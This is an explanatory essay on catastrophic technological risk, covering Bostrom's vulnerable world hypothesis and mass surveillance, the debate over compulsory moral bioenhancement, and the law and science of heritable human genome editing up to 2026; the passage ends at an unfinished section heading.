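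States have a reason to strike first when a new technology lets them escape retaliation or threatens to leave them permanently behind. Bostrom suggests that AI, biological weapons, vast swarms of killer drones and atomically precise manufacturing could create this incentive. He also notes that advances in AI, drones and remote sensing already threaten the deterrent value of small nuclear arsenals. A race to superintelligence could create a related problem, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. Genetic enhancement seems to give states less reason to strike first, because its benefits arrive slowly enough for rivals to respond.

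### The risk of lasting tyranny

The most serious objection to the Panopticon is that a bad government could abuse it. Bostrom concedes that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority leave dissenters nowhere to hide. A world government would also be a single point of failure, since no rival country would remain to show a better way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a global government's constitution could last an extremely long time if AI helped enforce it.

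Good intentions at the start are a weak safeguard. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the researcher Steven Feldstein's finding that even democracies with strong oversight often fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes. *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that any government charged with preventing every catastrophe must first stay in power, and so would have to crush dissent. If 15% of humanity resisted and the government killed them, it would cause the devastation it existed to prevent.

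Bostrom replies that careful design could limit abuse. The system might need the consent of several independent bodies to operate, and each official might see only the information needed for a particular decision. He also suggests that a system designed in calm conditions might keep a frightened government from building a cruder one after an attack, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting if the protection were good enough.

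Suppose there is a 10% chance that an easily used weapon will devastate civilisation this century, and the Panopticon would cut this to 1%. If it also creates a 5% chance of permanent tyranny, it is worth having only if tyranny is less than 1.8 times as bad as the devastation, even before counting the loss of privacy. That test is hard to pass under Bostrom's own definitions, because a tyranny that permanently blocked progress would count as an existential catastrophe, while humanity might recover from the devastation in the 2019 hypothesis. The Panopticon looks much more worthwhile if the weapon would kill everyone.

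The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule creates people who want to destroy civilisation, so harsh surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to stop. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is thin evidence, though the mechanism is plausible. By Bostrom's arithmetic, doubling or halving the number of would-be destroyers would change the risk only modestly.

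### Inventions that protect against one another

In the simplest version of the urn model, each invention is an independent, random draw, but real inventions aren't like that. Ćirković thinks researchers should map how technologies depend on one another and find the dangerous ones before anybody builds them. He compares this to the work of a mechanic, who can repair a car without inspecting every part. But a good map of dangerous technologies would also help attackers. Nielsen cites Esvelt, who was alarmed by a project to publish the genomes of animal viruses ranked by the threat they pose.

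*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further, using the links between inventions to argue that faster progress can make people safer if every black ball has an antidote, such as a vaccine for an engineered virus. If an urn holds one black ball and its antidote, drawing one at a time gives a 50% chance of getting the black ball first, while drawing both together gives no chance of facing it unprotected. If the antidote comes later, faster research shortens the wait.

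Bostrom allows for much of this, saying that the urn needs modifying and that a vulnerability closes once people can afford an adequate defence. The essay also assumes that an antidote is useful as soon as it is discovered, but someone has to manufacture a vaccine and get it to billions of people, and faster research may do little to shorten that stage. The essay argues that every black ball almost certainly has an antidote, partly because harmless inventions are so much more numerous, but a million harmless inventions may include none that stops a particular weapon. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a similar reason for pessimism about relying on defence, which would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction.

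### Nielsen's search for safety without central control

Nielsen takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but dislikes the remedy. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under present government. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum. He also argues that no technology is dangerous in isolation. A virus that would kill one population may be harmless to another with immunity, and fire is less dangerous in a city with fire brigades and fire-resistant buildings.

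He admits that the historical record supports the optimists. People have usually allowed innovation and dealt with problems when they appeared, as they did after the early crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. But, as with Kurzweil's computer viruses, this works only if people survive the early failures. Nielsen worries about what he calls "dominant recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods of mass destruction that no plausible defence could stop. He reluctantly thinks some increase in surveillance is likely to be necessary to guard against them.

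Nielsen proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while preserving or even increasing people's freedom. "Provably" here means very strong guarantees, since nobody can give a mathematical proof about a whole society. He wants institutions with opposing interests to check one another, and cryptography to limit what each can learn.

Nielsen gives the example of companies that make DNA to order. Members of an industry consortium, which by his account do about 80% of this work, check orders against a list of known pathogens and screen their customers. They keep records of the orders for at least eight years, so they and anyone who hacks them can see what their customers are researching. A better system would check an encrypted copy of each sequence, so that the screening service never learned what the customer wanted. It would also keep the list of pathogens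 secret. The records would stay encrypted unless a new pathogen appeared, in which case an independent authority could release a key, much as a judge issues a search warrant. A group called SecureDNA has built a prototype with some of these features. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests a similar way to monitor people, using AI monitors whose memories are regularly wiped.

This approach is much more limited than the Panopticon, and also less complete. DNA screening works because most orders pass through a few companies, and no such bottleneck exists for glass and batteries. Customers can evade the present screening fairly easily, and some suppliers remain outside the consortium. Defenders can also be dangerous. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, in which letters posted to American media and political offices killed five people.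 Nielsen calls his proposal an idea of last resort and doesn't claim to know that it would work once recipes for ruin had spread widely.

### A conditional conclusion

Bostrom leaves open whether the urn holds a black ball, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it doesn't. Nielsen adds that no ordinary test could settle the question, because the hypothesis covers every technology people might ever invent.

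Bostrom establishes only a conditional claim. If someone discovers a cheap way to kill enough people to devastate civilisation, using materials that are already everywhere and before any defence is ready, no police force today could stop everyone willing to use it, and no international body could make every government try. Part of this claim is true by definition, since Bostrom counts a technology as a black ball only if it would devastate a world governed like ours. His easy-bomb story supports the rest by showing how secrecy, confiscation and the threat of punishment could all fail at once.

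## Making people morally better before making them more powerful

Bostrom's surveillance network would catch people intent on mass destruction but would not change their motives. In a 2008 paper, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed changing those motives. They argued that science was giving more and more people the means of mass destruction, and that traditional moral education was too slow to make those people safe. They therefore wanted research into moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or genetic changes to make people more altruistic and fair.

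In a later defence of the argument, *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) point out that for most of history humans lived in small groups with simple tools and could affect only their immediate surroundings. Our moral psychology evolved to suit those conditions. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* lists some of the resulting biases, such as caring far more about relatives than strangers and far more about next year than the next century. These biases did limited damage when people had only simple weapons such as spears.

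### The argument of 2008

John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the five claims in which the two philosophers summed up their case. In plainer words, they are:

1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even single people become able to harm millions. Cognitive enhancement, which improves abilities such as memory and reasoning, would speed this up.
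3. In a population as large as the Earth's, a few people are bound to want to cause such harm, unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale isn't possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect a bad thing, and cognitive enhancement makes it worse, until people find and apply an effective moral enhancement.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu concluded that a safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it.

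Persson and Savulescu most fear what they call Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. A nuclear war that killed every sentient creature would qualify. The term is narrower than Bostrom's "existential catastrophe", which also covers a permanent tyranny whose subjects still have lives worth living.

### Is it easier to harm than to benefit?

Almost anyone with a car could drive into a crowd today and kill several people. Very few drivers will ever have the chance to save as many, because other people must first be in danger and the driver must be in a position to help. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu made the same point with the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, in which a student with two handguns killed 32 people, most of them within minutes. They thought people could almost never save 32 lives so quickly.

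Harris calls this "manifestly absurd". Someone who raises the alarm at a school fire may save hundreds of children in a few minutes. In December 2009, passenger Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu reply that they never denied such rescues happen. They meant that opportunities to rescue are rare and outside the rescuer's control, while opportunities to kill exist every day.

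Harris's better example is smallpox, which vaccination eradicated. He argues that a permanent remedy probably saves at least as many people as the disease had killed. Persson and Savulescu answer that smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization's campaign to end it lasted from 1967 to 1977 and had to reach every country, including the worst governed. A group that released the virus in the world's major airports could kill as many people much faster. Spreading smallpox also takes less knowledge than stopping it. English settlers spread it by handing out infected blankets, but protecting people from it required a vaccine.

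Harris is right that people can do good on the scale of the worst harms. At the twentieth century's average of 3 million deaths a year, eradicating smallpox would have saved roughly 150 million lives by now. But eradication took the cooperation of every government, and a handful of people could undo it. For anyone worried about small groups with powerful weapons, this difference in how many people are needed matters more than the number of lives saved or lost.

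Persson and Savulescu also argue, more abstractly, that killing someone does more harm than saving someone does good. They compare a life to a house of cards, because it depends on a huge number of conditions and removing any one of them is enough to end it. In their view, a killer takes away the victim's whole future, while a rescuer supplies just one of the many things the rescued person's future depends on.

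That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own definition of a benefit as making somebody better off than they would have been without the act. By this measure, saving a woman from drowning gives her all the years she goes on to live, the same years that drowning her would have taken away. The house of cards example supports a more modest claim, that there are many more ways to wreck a working system than to keep it working. Harris objects that a good person could save the world by killing the owner of a doomsday machine just before he used it. They reply that somebody else might build another one tomorrow, and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

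In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), Persson and Savulescu return to the subject and respond to the philosopher William MacAskill's case for optimism about the long-term future. MacAskill had argued that people sometimes do good for its own sake but hardly ever do evil for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu accept this but deny that it helps much. People who merely want money or power may cause terrible harm as a side effect, and accidents are more likely to break a complex system than to improve it. They add that technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but nothing that can do a comparable amount of good, though Harris would presumably cite vaccines as a counterexample.

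### How many people would a programme have to change?

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people could cause a catastrophe, and that 1 in 100,000 of those 800,000 people would do it. That makes eight people. A moral enhancement that halved this number would be a remarkable achievement by the standards of psychiatry or criminal justice, but it would leave four. If four is the average and such people turn up independently of one another, the chance of there being at least one is 1 − e^−4, or about 98%, compared with 99.97% without the enhancement.

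To bring the expected number of would-be destroyers below 0.1, the programme would have to remove almost 99% of them. Even then, the chance that at least one remained would be nearly 10%. If 5% escaped treatment and it worked perfectly on the rest, the chance would be 33%. If 5% escaped and it worked on only nine in ten of the rest, the chance would be 69%.

This arithmetic explains why Persson and Savulescu wanted compulsion, since a voluntary programme would probably miss the people it was for. It also weakens their case, because, as Harris points out, they talk of eliminating a risk that a single person could bring about, when even universal moral enhancement would only reduce malevolence. Persson and Savulescu say that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, but they don't claim that it would be enough alone, and they say that incompetence and negligence would remain.

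A programme might work better if it focused on the 800,000 people who have the ability. A commenter on a 2014 blog post about moral enhancement imagined employers preferring enhanced police officers, doctors and teachers, so that ambitious people would take the treatment to get ahead. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses could require the treatment as a condition of employment. But someone planning mass murder could avoid those jobs, and the number of people who would need treatment would keep growing as the tools got cheaper.

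In *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, Gibson (2020) thinks a voluntary programme could protect people who never take part. Vaccines protect unvaccinated people because once enough others are immune, an infection runs out of new hosts. Gibson argues that conduct spreads in a similar way. In one study of workplaces, a rude act affected people who had never met the person who started it. If enough people took a moral enhancement, people would imitate bad behaviour less and good behaviour more.

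Gibson doesn't give a figure for "enough", and accepts that human behaviour may be too complicated for anyone to find one. If the simplest formula for infectious disease applied, the figure would depend on how many others each wrongdoer inspired. An infection dies away once more than 1 − 1/*R* of people are immune, where *R* is the number of new cases each case produces in a population with no immunity. The programme would therefore have to cover more than half the population if each wrongdoer inspired two others, and more than 90% if each inspired ten. Gibson concedes that the threshold might be so high that only compulsion could reach it, and that many governments already struggle to keep up ordinary vaccination rates.

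A bigger difficulty is that herd immunity stops chains of transmission but doesn't prevent the first case. Public health can tolerate a few isolated cases of measles, but a single case of Ultimate Harm would be the disaster the programme is meant to prevent. Gibson accepts this too, and would leave the remaining cases to the police and counterterrorism agencies. How much the programme helped would then depend on how people come to want mass destruction. If seven of the eight people in the example had picked up the idea from others, as members of a cult do, breaking every chain would still leave one such person on average, and a 63% chance of at least one.

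### Freedom

Harris supports most kinds of enhancement but objects to moral enhancement. He draws on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and reads the line as an account of freedom. On his reading, people can know what is good without doing it, and a person who cannot do wrong deserves no credit for doing right. He hopes he would choose freedom over survival if he had to choose.

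Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma. If people can be free even though earlier causes determine everything they do, then a drug that causes them to do what they think right more often takes no freedom away. If freedom instead requires that nothing determine their choices in advance, then no drug could determine them either. They add that a decent person already finds it psychologically impossible to torture a child, and nobody thinks of that person as a robot.

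This is a good answer to Harris, but it covers only the person who takes the drug. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow looks at who gives it to them. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Sparrow applies this to the God Machine, an imaginary computer that Savulescu and Persson use to test our intuitions, which would monitor everyone's intentions and intervene only to stop seriously immoral ones. Sparrow thinks that even people who never triggered it would live under its power. He also thinks education differs from medication here, because a teacher has to be ready to give reasons and a pupil can argue back.

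Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reply that the machine would leave people extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies the restrictions. This is hard to reject in principle, because the victims of a massacre lose their freedom along with their lives, and nobody has a right to commit one. But the machine they defend never makes mistakes and has no owner. A real programme would have administrators, and Sparrow's worry about power applies fully to them.

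The philosopher Vojin Rakić has argued that compulsory moral enhancement would be an Ultimate Harm because it would deprive humanity of its free will. This seems to stretch the term, since lives with less freedom can still be worth living. Rakić would make the treatment voluntary instead. Gibson says that Persson and Savulescu have also moved away from compulsion in their more recent work. That makes their proposal easier to accept, but it brings back the problem that some people would refuse the treatment.

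### Hitting the right target

A treatment also has to change the right thing. The philosopher Thomas Douglas suggested in 2008 that researchers could start with emotions that interfere with morality, such as a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. Harris doubts that racism is just a reaction like a fear of spiders, because racists hold false beliefs, which argument and education can correct. He also doubts that any drug could weaken bad aversions and spare good ones, like a strong aversion to someone who tortures the people we love.

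Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which they regard as the core of morality. The sense of justice would keep anger in proportion. They accept that these changes might loosen family ties somewhat, and welcome this where those ties lead to nepotism. As evidence that altruism has a biological basis, they cite the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's claim that women on average have more empathy than men. They suggest making men in general more like the men who resemble women in empathy and aggression. Even if Baron-Cohen is right about the averages, we can't infer from a difference between the sexes which biological change would increase empathy, or what else that change would alter.

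More empathy may not make people morally better. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that a more empathetic person may treat members of their own group better and retaliate more harshly against outsiders. Sparrow makes a similar point about ecstasy, which encourages compassion but won't help when morality requires people to follow an abstract principle or to help distant strangers. Under the definition in *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity*, a moral enhancement must make someone more likely to consider another person's welfare in some situation, without making them less likely to do so in any other situation or towards anyone else. A drug that made people treat outsiders worse would therefore not qualify, even if they treated their own group better.

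The treatment could also strengthen the wrong conviction. In *Moral Blindness*, a reply to his opponents, Harris (2016) distinguishes improving people's morality from increasing their motivation to be moral. Many terrorists are already highly motivated and believe that killing is their duty. A drug that only strengthened their resolve to do what they thought right would make them more dangerous.

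### Would cleverer people be enough?

Harris thinks the best way to make people morally better is to improve their minds. He credits education, public disapproval and law with a dramatic fall in racism over the past century. Cleverer scientists could also develop vaccines against engineered diseases and find ways to deflect asteroids, which improving people's character would not do. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have global village idiots, who could cause a disaster by accident. Harris therefore thinks it reckless to hold back cognitive enhancement while people die every day of causes it might help to prevent.

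Persson and Savulescu say they never asked anyone to hold back scientific progress. They originally claimed that it makes things worse "in one respect". They have since speculated that it has made things worse on balance from about the time it made Ultimate Harm possible, and that this holds for as long as people can't responsibly handle the means of causing it. Even so, they want research to continue because moral bioenhancement depends on it.

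They also point to weakness of will. Harris himself says that we are "lamentably bad" at doing what we know we should, and more knowledge doesn't obviously help a person who already knows. Their example is hormonal treatment that lowers the sex drive of paedophiles and so reduces the risk that they will abuse children. They say no cognitive enhancement works as well. This is probably their best case, but it concerns a small group with a specific and recognisable problem, and would-be mass murderers seldom seek treatment. Whether higher intelligence tends to bring wisdom is a separate empirical question.

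### Moral enhancement needs the science it is meant to restrain

Elizabeth Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, noticed a tension in the 2008 paper. The paper acknowledged that making people more altruistic by biological means would require significant scientific advances. Cognitive enhancement would bring those advances sooner, so slowing it down would delay the remedy as well as the dangers of cognitive enhancement. Existing weapons would remain a danger in the meantime.

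Fenton also objects to how they weigh the benefits of scientific progress against its risks. They had compared it to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which it would be "almost crazy" to enter. Fenton replies that the gain is small only for people who are already comfortable. It could be very large for someone facing disease or crop failure, and for humanity as a whole it might include a solution to climate change. Their argument survives this correction, because even a larger gain may not justify risking the loss of everything. Neither side has an estimate of how much cognitive enhancement would raise that risk.

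In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese propose a way around the delay. Regulators would at first allow new cognitive enhancements only for scientists working on moral enhancement. Once those scientists had developed a safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone could receive cognitive enhancement if they took the moral enhancement first. The plan would keep the number of newly powerful people small at the start, and would give people who want cognitive enhancement a reason to accept moral enhancement.

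This plan relies on keeping the early enhancements inside one profession, although students and armies would also highly value a pill that improves memory. The selected researchers would be unusually intelligent experts in altering human behaviour, and no treatment would yet exist to ensure that they used their knowledge well. Working on protection doesn't guarantee good character, as the case of the biodefence researcher blamed for the 2001 anthrax attacks illustrates.

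### Who would run the programme?

If human beings are too morally defective to manage their technology, they may also be too defective to manage moral enhancement. Andersson (2014) argues in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To* that rules written before anyone is treated will reflect the moral faults of the people who write them, while treatment that begins before there are rules will not be properly supervised. Proponents could avoid this problem by dropping the premise that people are so defective, but that would also remove the reason for moral enhancement.

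In this strong form, the objection is too broad. A commenter pointed out that it applies equally to moral education, because parents and teachers have moral faults too. People may also judge well most of the time and fail only occasionally, but catastrophically. They could guard against those failures while their judgment is good, as a smoker might throw away cigarettes when the craving is weak. Andersson accepts the parallel with education but thinks drugs carry more risk, partly because people can always ignore a lecture.

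Sparrow's political version of the objection is harder to answer. A technology that reliably changes motives could make people docile as well as good, and docility is probably easier to produce. Authoritarian governments would want the technology to make their citizens docile. A dictator could also claim that tests proved him morally superior, and his critics would struggle to show that the tests were bogus because people disagree about what morality requires. A country would need strong democratic institutions and citizens who respect one another's rights before anyone could trust its government with this power. Sparrow thinks such a country probably wouldn't need moral enhancement.

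The last step is too quick. Sparrow blames war, terrorism, climate change and the threat from weapons of mass destruction mostly on economic and political inequality, and sees little reason to doubt that societies could solve these problems by addressing it. But even a fair and well-run democracy can contain one person who has a lethal virus and wants to release it, so good government might make the programme safe without making it unnecessary. If only well-governed countries can run the programme safely, however, it would not reach people elsewhere. That matters because the worked example had only eight would-be destroyers at its last census, and they could be anywhere.

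### What the candidate treatments do

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and social bonding, was for some years the most popular candidate. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported in *Nature* on a game in which one player can give money to a stranger, who then decides how much to give back. Of the 29 men who inhaled oxytocin before playing the giver, 45% handed over the maximum, compared with 21% of the 29 who inhaled a placebo. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including one of the original authors, ran a registered replication with 677 participants and found no overall effect on trust. Andersson had already wondered why trust mattered here. Greater trust would do little to stop an attacker and might make his victims easier to deceive.

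Citalopram is an SSRI, an antidepressant that increases the action of the brain chemical serotonin. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues found that a single dose made people less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, when the harm was vivid. It also made them more willing to accept unfair offers of money, perhaps because turning one down also costs the other player money. One could call that kindness or submissiveness, and either would suit Sparrow's dictator.

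A 2015 experiment by Crockett's group measured aversion to harm more directly. About 90 people took citalopram or a placebo and then chose how much money to give up to prevent painful electric shocks. On the placebo, they paid about 44p to spare a stranger one shock and 35p to spare themselves. On citalopram, they paid about 73p and 60p. The drug seems to have increased their aversion to harm in general without making them more altruistic, since they valued the stranger's pain relative to their own about as much as on the placebo.

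Psychedelics such as psilocybin and LSD have attracted attention more recently. Streicher, Register and colleagues (2025), in *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, explain that these drugs temporarily change how parts of the brain connect, which may help some users break harmful habits of thought. That would be a broader effect than strengthening or weakening a single emotion. The reported benefits include patience, compassion and concern for others. But Streicher and colleagues also describe growing calls to study the harms, including the risk that users become more suggestible and charismatic leaders exploit them. That could undermine a programme meant to stop doomsday cults. Their article sets out a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments and does not test whether the drugs make people behave better.

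The philosophical debate is far ahead of the pharmacology. Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, reviewed 85 articles and concluded that many authors overestimated what was feasible and paid little attention to safety and side effects. They recommended studying treatments for particular moral disorders instead of trying to enhance all of humanity. Persson and Savulescu themselves admitted that finding and applying the techniques would take "quite possibly too much time".

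Even a promising drug would be hard to test. If one person in 100,000 is willing to kill millions, a trial with 10,000 participants would probably include no such person. Researchers would have to guess how such a person would respond to the drug from games played for small sums of money. Harris thinks we would find out whether moral enhancement worked only after everyone had taken it and a long time had passed without an attack.

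## The ban on gene-edited babies, from 2018 to 2026

A Chinese scientist has already changed children's genes before birth, whereas nobody has started a programme of moral enhancement. Heritable genome editing means altering the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. Many countries forbid using it to start a pregnancy. Their laws are the closest thing to a worldwide ban on a technology that could enhance people, so they offer some evidence of how such a ban works.

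### How editing works and what can go wrong

DNA has two strands built from four chemical "letters", A, C, G and T. CRISPR-Cas9 has two parts, a protein that cuts DNA and a short guide molecule that leads the protein to a matching sequence. The protein cuts both strands. When the cell rejoins the ends, it often loses or adds a few letters, which is usually enough to disable a gene.

A base editor uses a weakened form of the same protein that nicks only one strand of the DNA. An attached enzyme converts one letter into another, such as A into G, and the cell copies the change to the other strand when it repairs the nick. Base editors can make only certain single-letter changes, but they don't break the chromosome.

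Both tools can edit the wrong site, because the guide sometimes binds to a sequence that differs from the target by a few letters. A cell that repairs a cut badly may also lose a long stretch of DNA or the whole chromosome. If the editor is still working after the embryo has copied its DNA, different cells can carry different edits, a condition called mosaicism. This makes testing unreliable, because clinics sample the outer layer of the embryo, which becomes the placenta, and the cells that become the child may carry different edits.

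Some editing errors would stay hidden for decades. Damage to a gene that suppresses tumours, for example, might not lead to cancer until middle age. Other errors could harm a descendant but not the edited person. Suppose editing disables one copy of the gene involved in cystic fibrosis. The child stays well, because one working copy is enough. But if 1 in 25 possible partners carries a faulty copy, as among people of northern European descent, each of that child's children has a 1/2 × 1/25 × 1/2 chance of having the disease, or 1%. If every carrier has two children, one of them on average inherits the error, so it doesn't become rarer over the generations.

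Treating a patient's blood or liver cells avoids the danger to descendants. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a baby boy, born in 2024 with a potentially fatal metabolic disorder, whose doctors corrected a single letter of DNA in his liver cells. If they had made a mistake, he would probably not have passed it on to his children.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, wanted to make children resistant to HIV. Most strains of the virus enter cells through a receptor made from the gene CCR5. Some people of European descent have a natural version of the gene that lacks 32 DNA letters, and those with two copies are highly resistant. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. They did not need gene editing, because clinics can already prevent infection by washing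 the sperm.

His team injected CRISPR into the eggs along with the sperm. Twin girls, given the pseudonyms Lulu and Nana, were born in the autumn of 2018. According to the data He presented, neither has the natural 32-letter deletion. One of Nana's copies of CCR5 had lost four letters and the other had gained one, which probably disables both. Lulu had one normal copy and one that had lost 15 letters, so she may have no protection. Nobody had studied these versions in a person. The geneticist Kiran Musunuru also saw signs of mosaicism in the data. Even a perfect edit would have had a drawback, because people without a working CCR5 seem more likely to fall seriously ill from West Nile virus.

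Investigators in Guangdong province reported that He Jiankui had raised his own money, avoided supervision and used a forged ethics approval. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so other people gave blood samples in place of the prospective fathers, who had HIV. Several American scientists knew something about his plans. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 and objected privately, but nobody spoke out publicly.

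On 25 November 2018, the journalist Antonio Regalado revealed the experiment in *MIT Technology Review*, using documents he had found in a Chinese register of clinical trials. He Jiankui then announced the births in online videos, and defended the work three days later at a scientific summit in Hong Kong. His university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two colleagues. By then a third edited child had been born to another couple.

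### The rules since then

Chinese health ministry guidelines had forbidden the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction since 2003, but they carried no criminal penalty of their own, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui with illegal medical practice. Since March 2021 the criminal code has specifically covered implanting an edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. Ethical guidelines issued in 2024 also rule out clinical research on heritable editing.

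The United States controls the practice through a rider, a condition attached to the annual bill that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The House of Representatives first proposed the rider in June 2015 (Reardon, 2015, *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*). Under the fiscal 2027 text now before Congress, the FDA may not spend money even to acknowledge an application to test a drug or biological product in research where someone has "intentionally created or modified" a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change, and any such application is treated as never received.

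The rider is worded this way because a trial can normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives an application, unless the agency objects. Under the rider, the 30 days never start, and running the trial anyway would be illegal. But the rider does not stop anyone from using private money to edit embryos in a laboratory dish.

Congress also has to renew the rider every year. In 2019 Congressman Sanford Bishop left it out of a draft bill, and his colleague Nita Lowey complained that the rider amounted to refusing every application regardless of merit. Both then agreed to restore it. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that Bishop had come to see it as a safeguard until the committees responsible for health policy acted. Darnovsky (2019), in *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification*, defended it for bringing the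 country closer to the rest of the developed world. Seven years later, Congress still relies on the rider.

The House passed the 2027 version on 4 June 2026, according to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026). The Senate had passed none of its 2027 spending bills by late November, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The government was running on a stopgap that expires on 11 December. Stopgaps normally keep the previous year's riders in force. If this rider lapsed, the FDA could start reviewing applications, but it could still reject them.

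Rules vary elsewhere. About 70 countries have laws against pregnancies with edited embryos, according to *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai*, a Lithuanian news report from Diena.lt. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the world's policies in 2020 and found no country that expressly allowed such pregnancies, though many had no relevant policy.

International summits have tried to set standards for heritable editing, but they can't bind anyone. In Washington in 2015, the first summit's organisers called it irresponsible to proceed without good evidence of safety and broad public agreement. In Hong Kong in 2018, the organisers condemned He's experiment but said it was time to define a responsible route towards trials. The London summit's organisers were more cautious in 2023, concluding that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time".

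Some scientists wanted a formal halt. In 2019 Eric Lander and 17 others called in *Nature* for a moratorium of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself under agreed conditions. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year moratorium. Their members develop treatments for existing patients and could lose a lot if another scandal turns the public against gene editing. The call has no legal force, but it carries some weight because it comes from people who know the tools and make money from them.

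### The Columbia experiment

In June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported unusually accurate editing of human embryos. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared CRISPR with a base editor at the same places in the genome. The targets were PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and HBG1 and HBG2, which help make fetal haemoglobin and can ease sickle cell disease if they stay active in adults. The team injected fertilised eggs, let them develop for a few days and read the DNA of individual cells.

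With CRISPR, the researchers failed in 17 of 48 attempts to copy the targeted stretches of DNA from 24 cells, which suggests that the DNA was often missing or broken. With the base editor, the copies were the normal length in all 124 samples tested at PCSK9, which came from 40 embryos. The chromosomes containing the targets were intact in all 117 cells tested. When the team injected the editor as a ready-made protein, 61% of cells had the PCSK9 edit in both copies of the gene, 23% had it in one and 16% in neither.

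About a third of the embryos that received the editor as a protein after fertilisation grew past the first few days. None did when the team instead injected RNA instructions for making the editor.

Two of the hazards, mosaicism and edits at wrong sites, remained. Seven of the nine embryos that the team could check at PCSK9 were mosaics. The guide for the haemoglobin genes led the editor to 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites, one of which was edited in about 37% of the DNA sequences read. The PCSK9 guide led it to only one wrong site in embryos, which was edited less than 1% of the time. A developer could therefore reduce edits at wrong sites by testing guides and discarding the bad ones.

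The version that *Nature* published on 9 September reported large deletions, which the June version had not found. They were much rarer than with CRISPR, but Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* lists them among the reasons to keep base editing out of the clinic. Their absence from the June version was weak evidence that base editing didn't cause them. If 2% of edited embryos had a large deletion, a study of 40 embryos would have about a 45% chance of finding none, even with a test that never missed one.

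The published results also include better news about mosaicism, since the edit reached every cell of the embryo in some experiments. Egli nevertheless says it is "currently not possible" to help parents this way safely, and he expects the study to discourage misuse.

Others drew a different lesson. *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* quotes the base-editing researcher Alexis Komor as saying, "The cat's out of the bag." Amander Clark of the University of California, Los Angeles, who took no part in the work, thought six years earlier that embryo editing had no future, but now thinks it might have one.

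A ban on pregnancies from edited embryos doesn't stop the tools from improving. Before the twins were born, Li, Liu and colleagues used base editors on abnormal embryos from fertility clinics (*Highly efficient and precise base editing in discarded human tripronuclear embryos*, 2017). Anyone who later wants to edit a child can learn from such research, though much of it has nothing to do with making babies. For example, another team used base editing to find out what a protein called NANOG does in early development, according to Nature Asia's *Base editing reveals essential factor in human embryogenesis* (2026).

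### The companies

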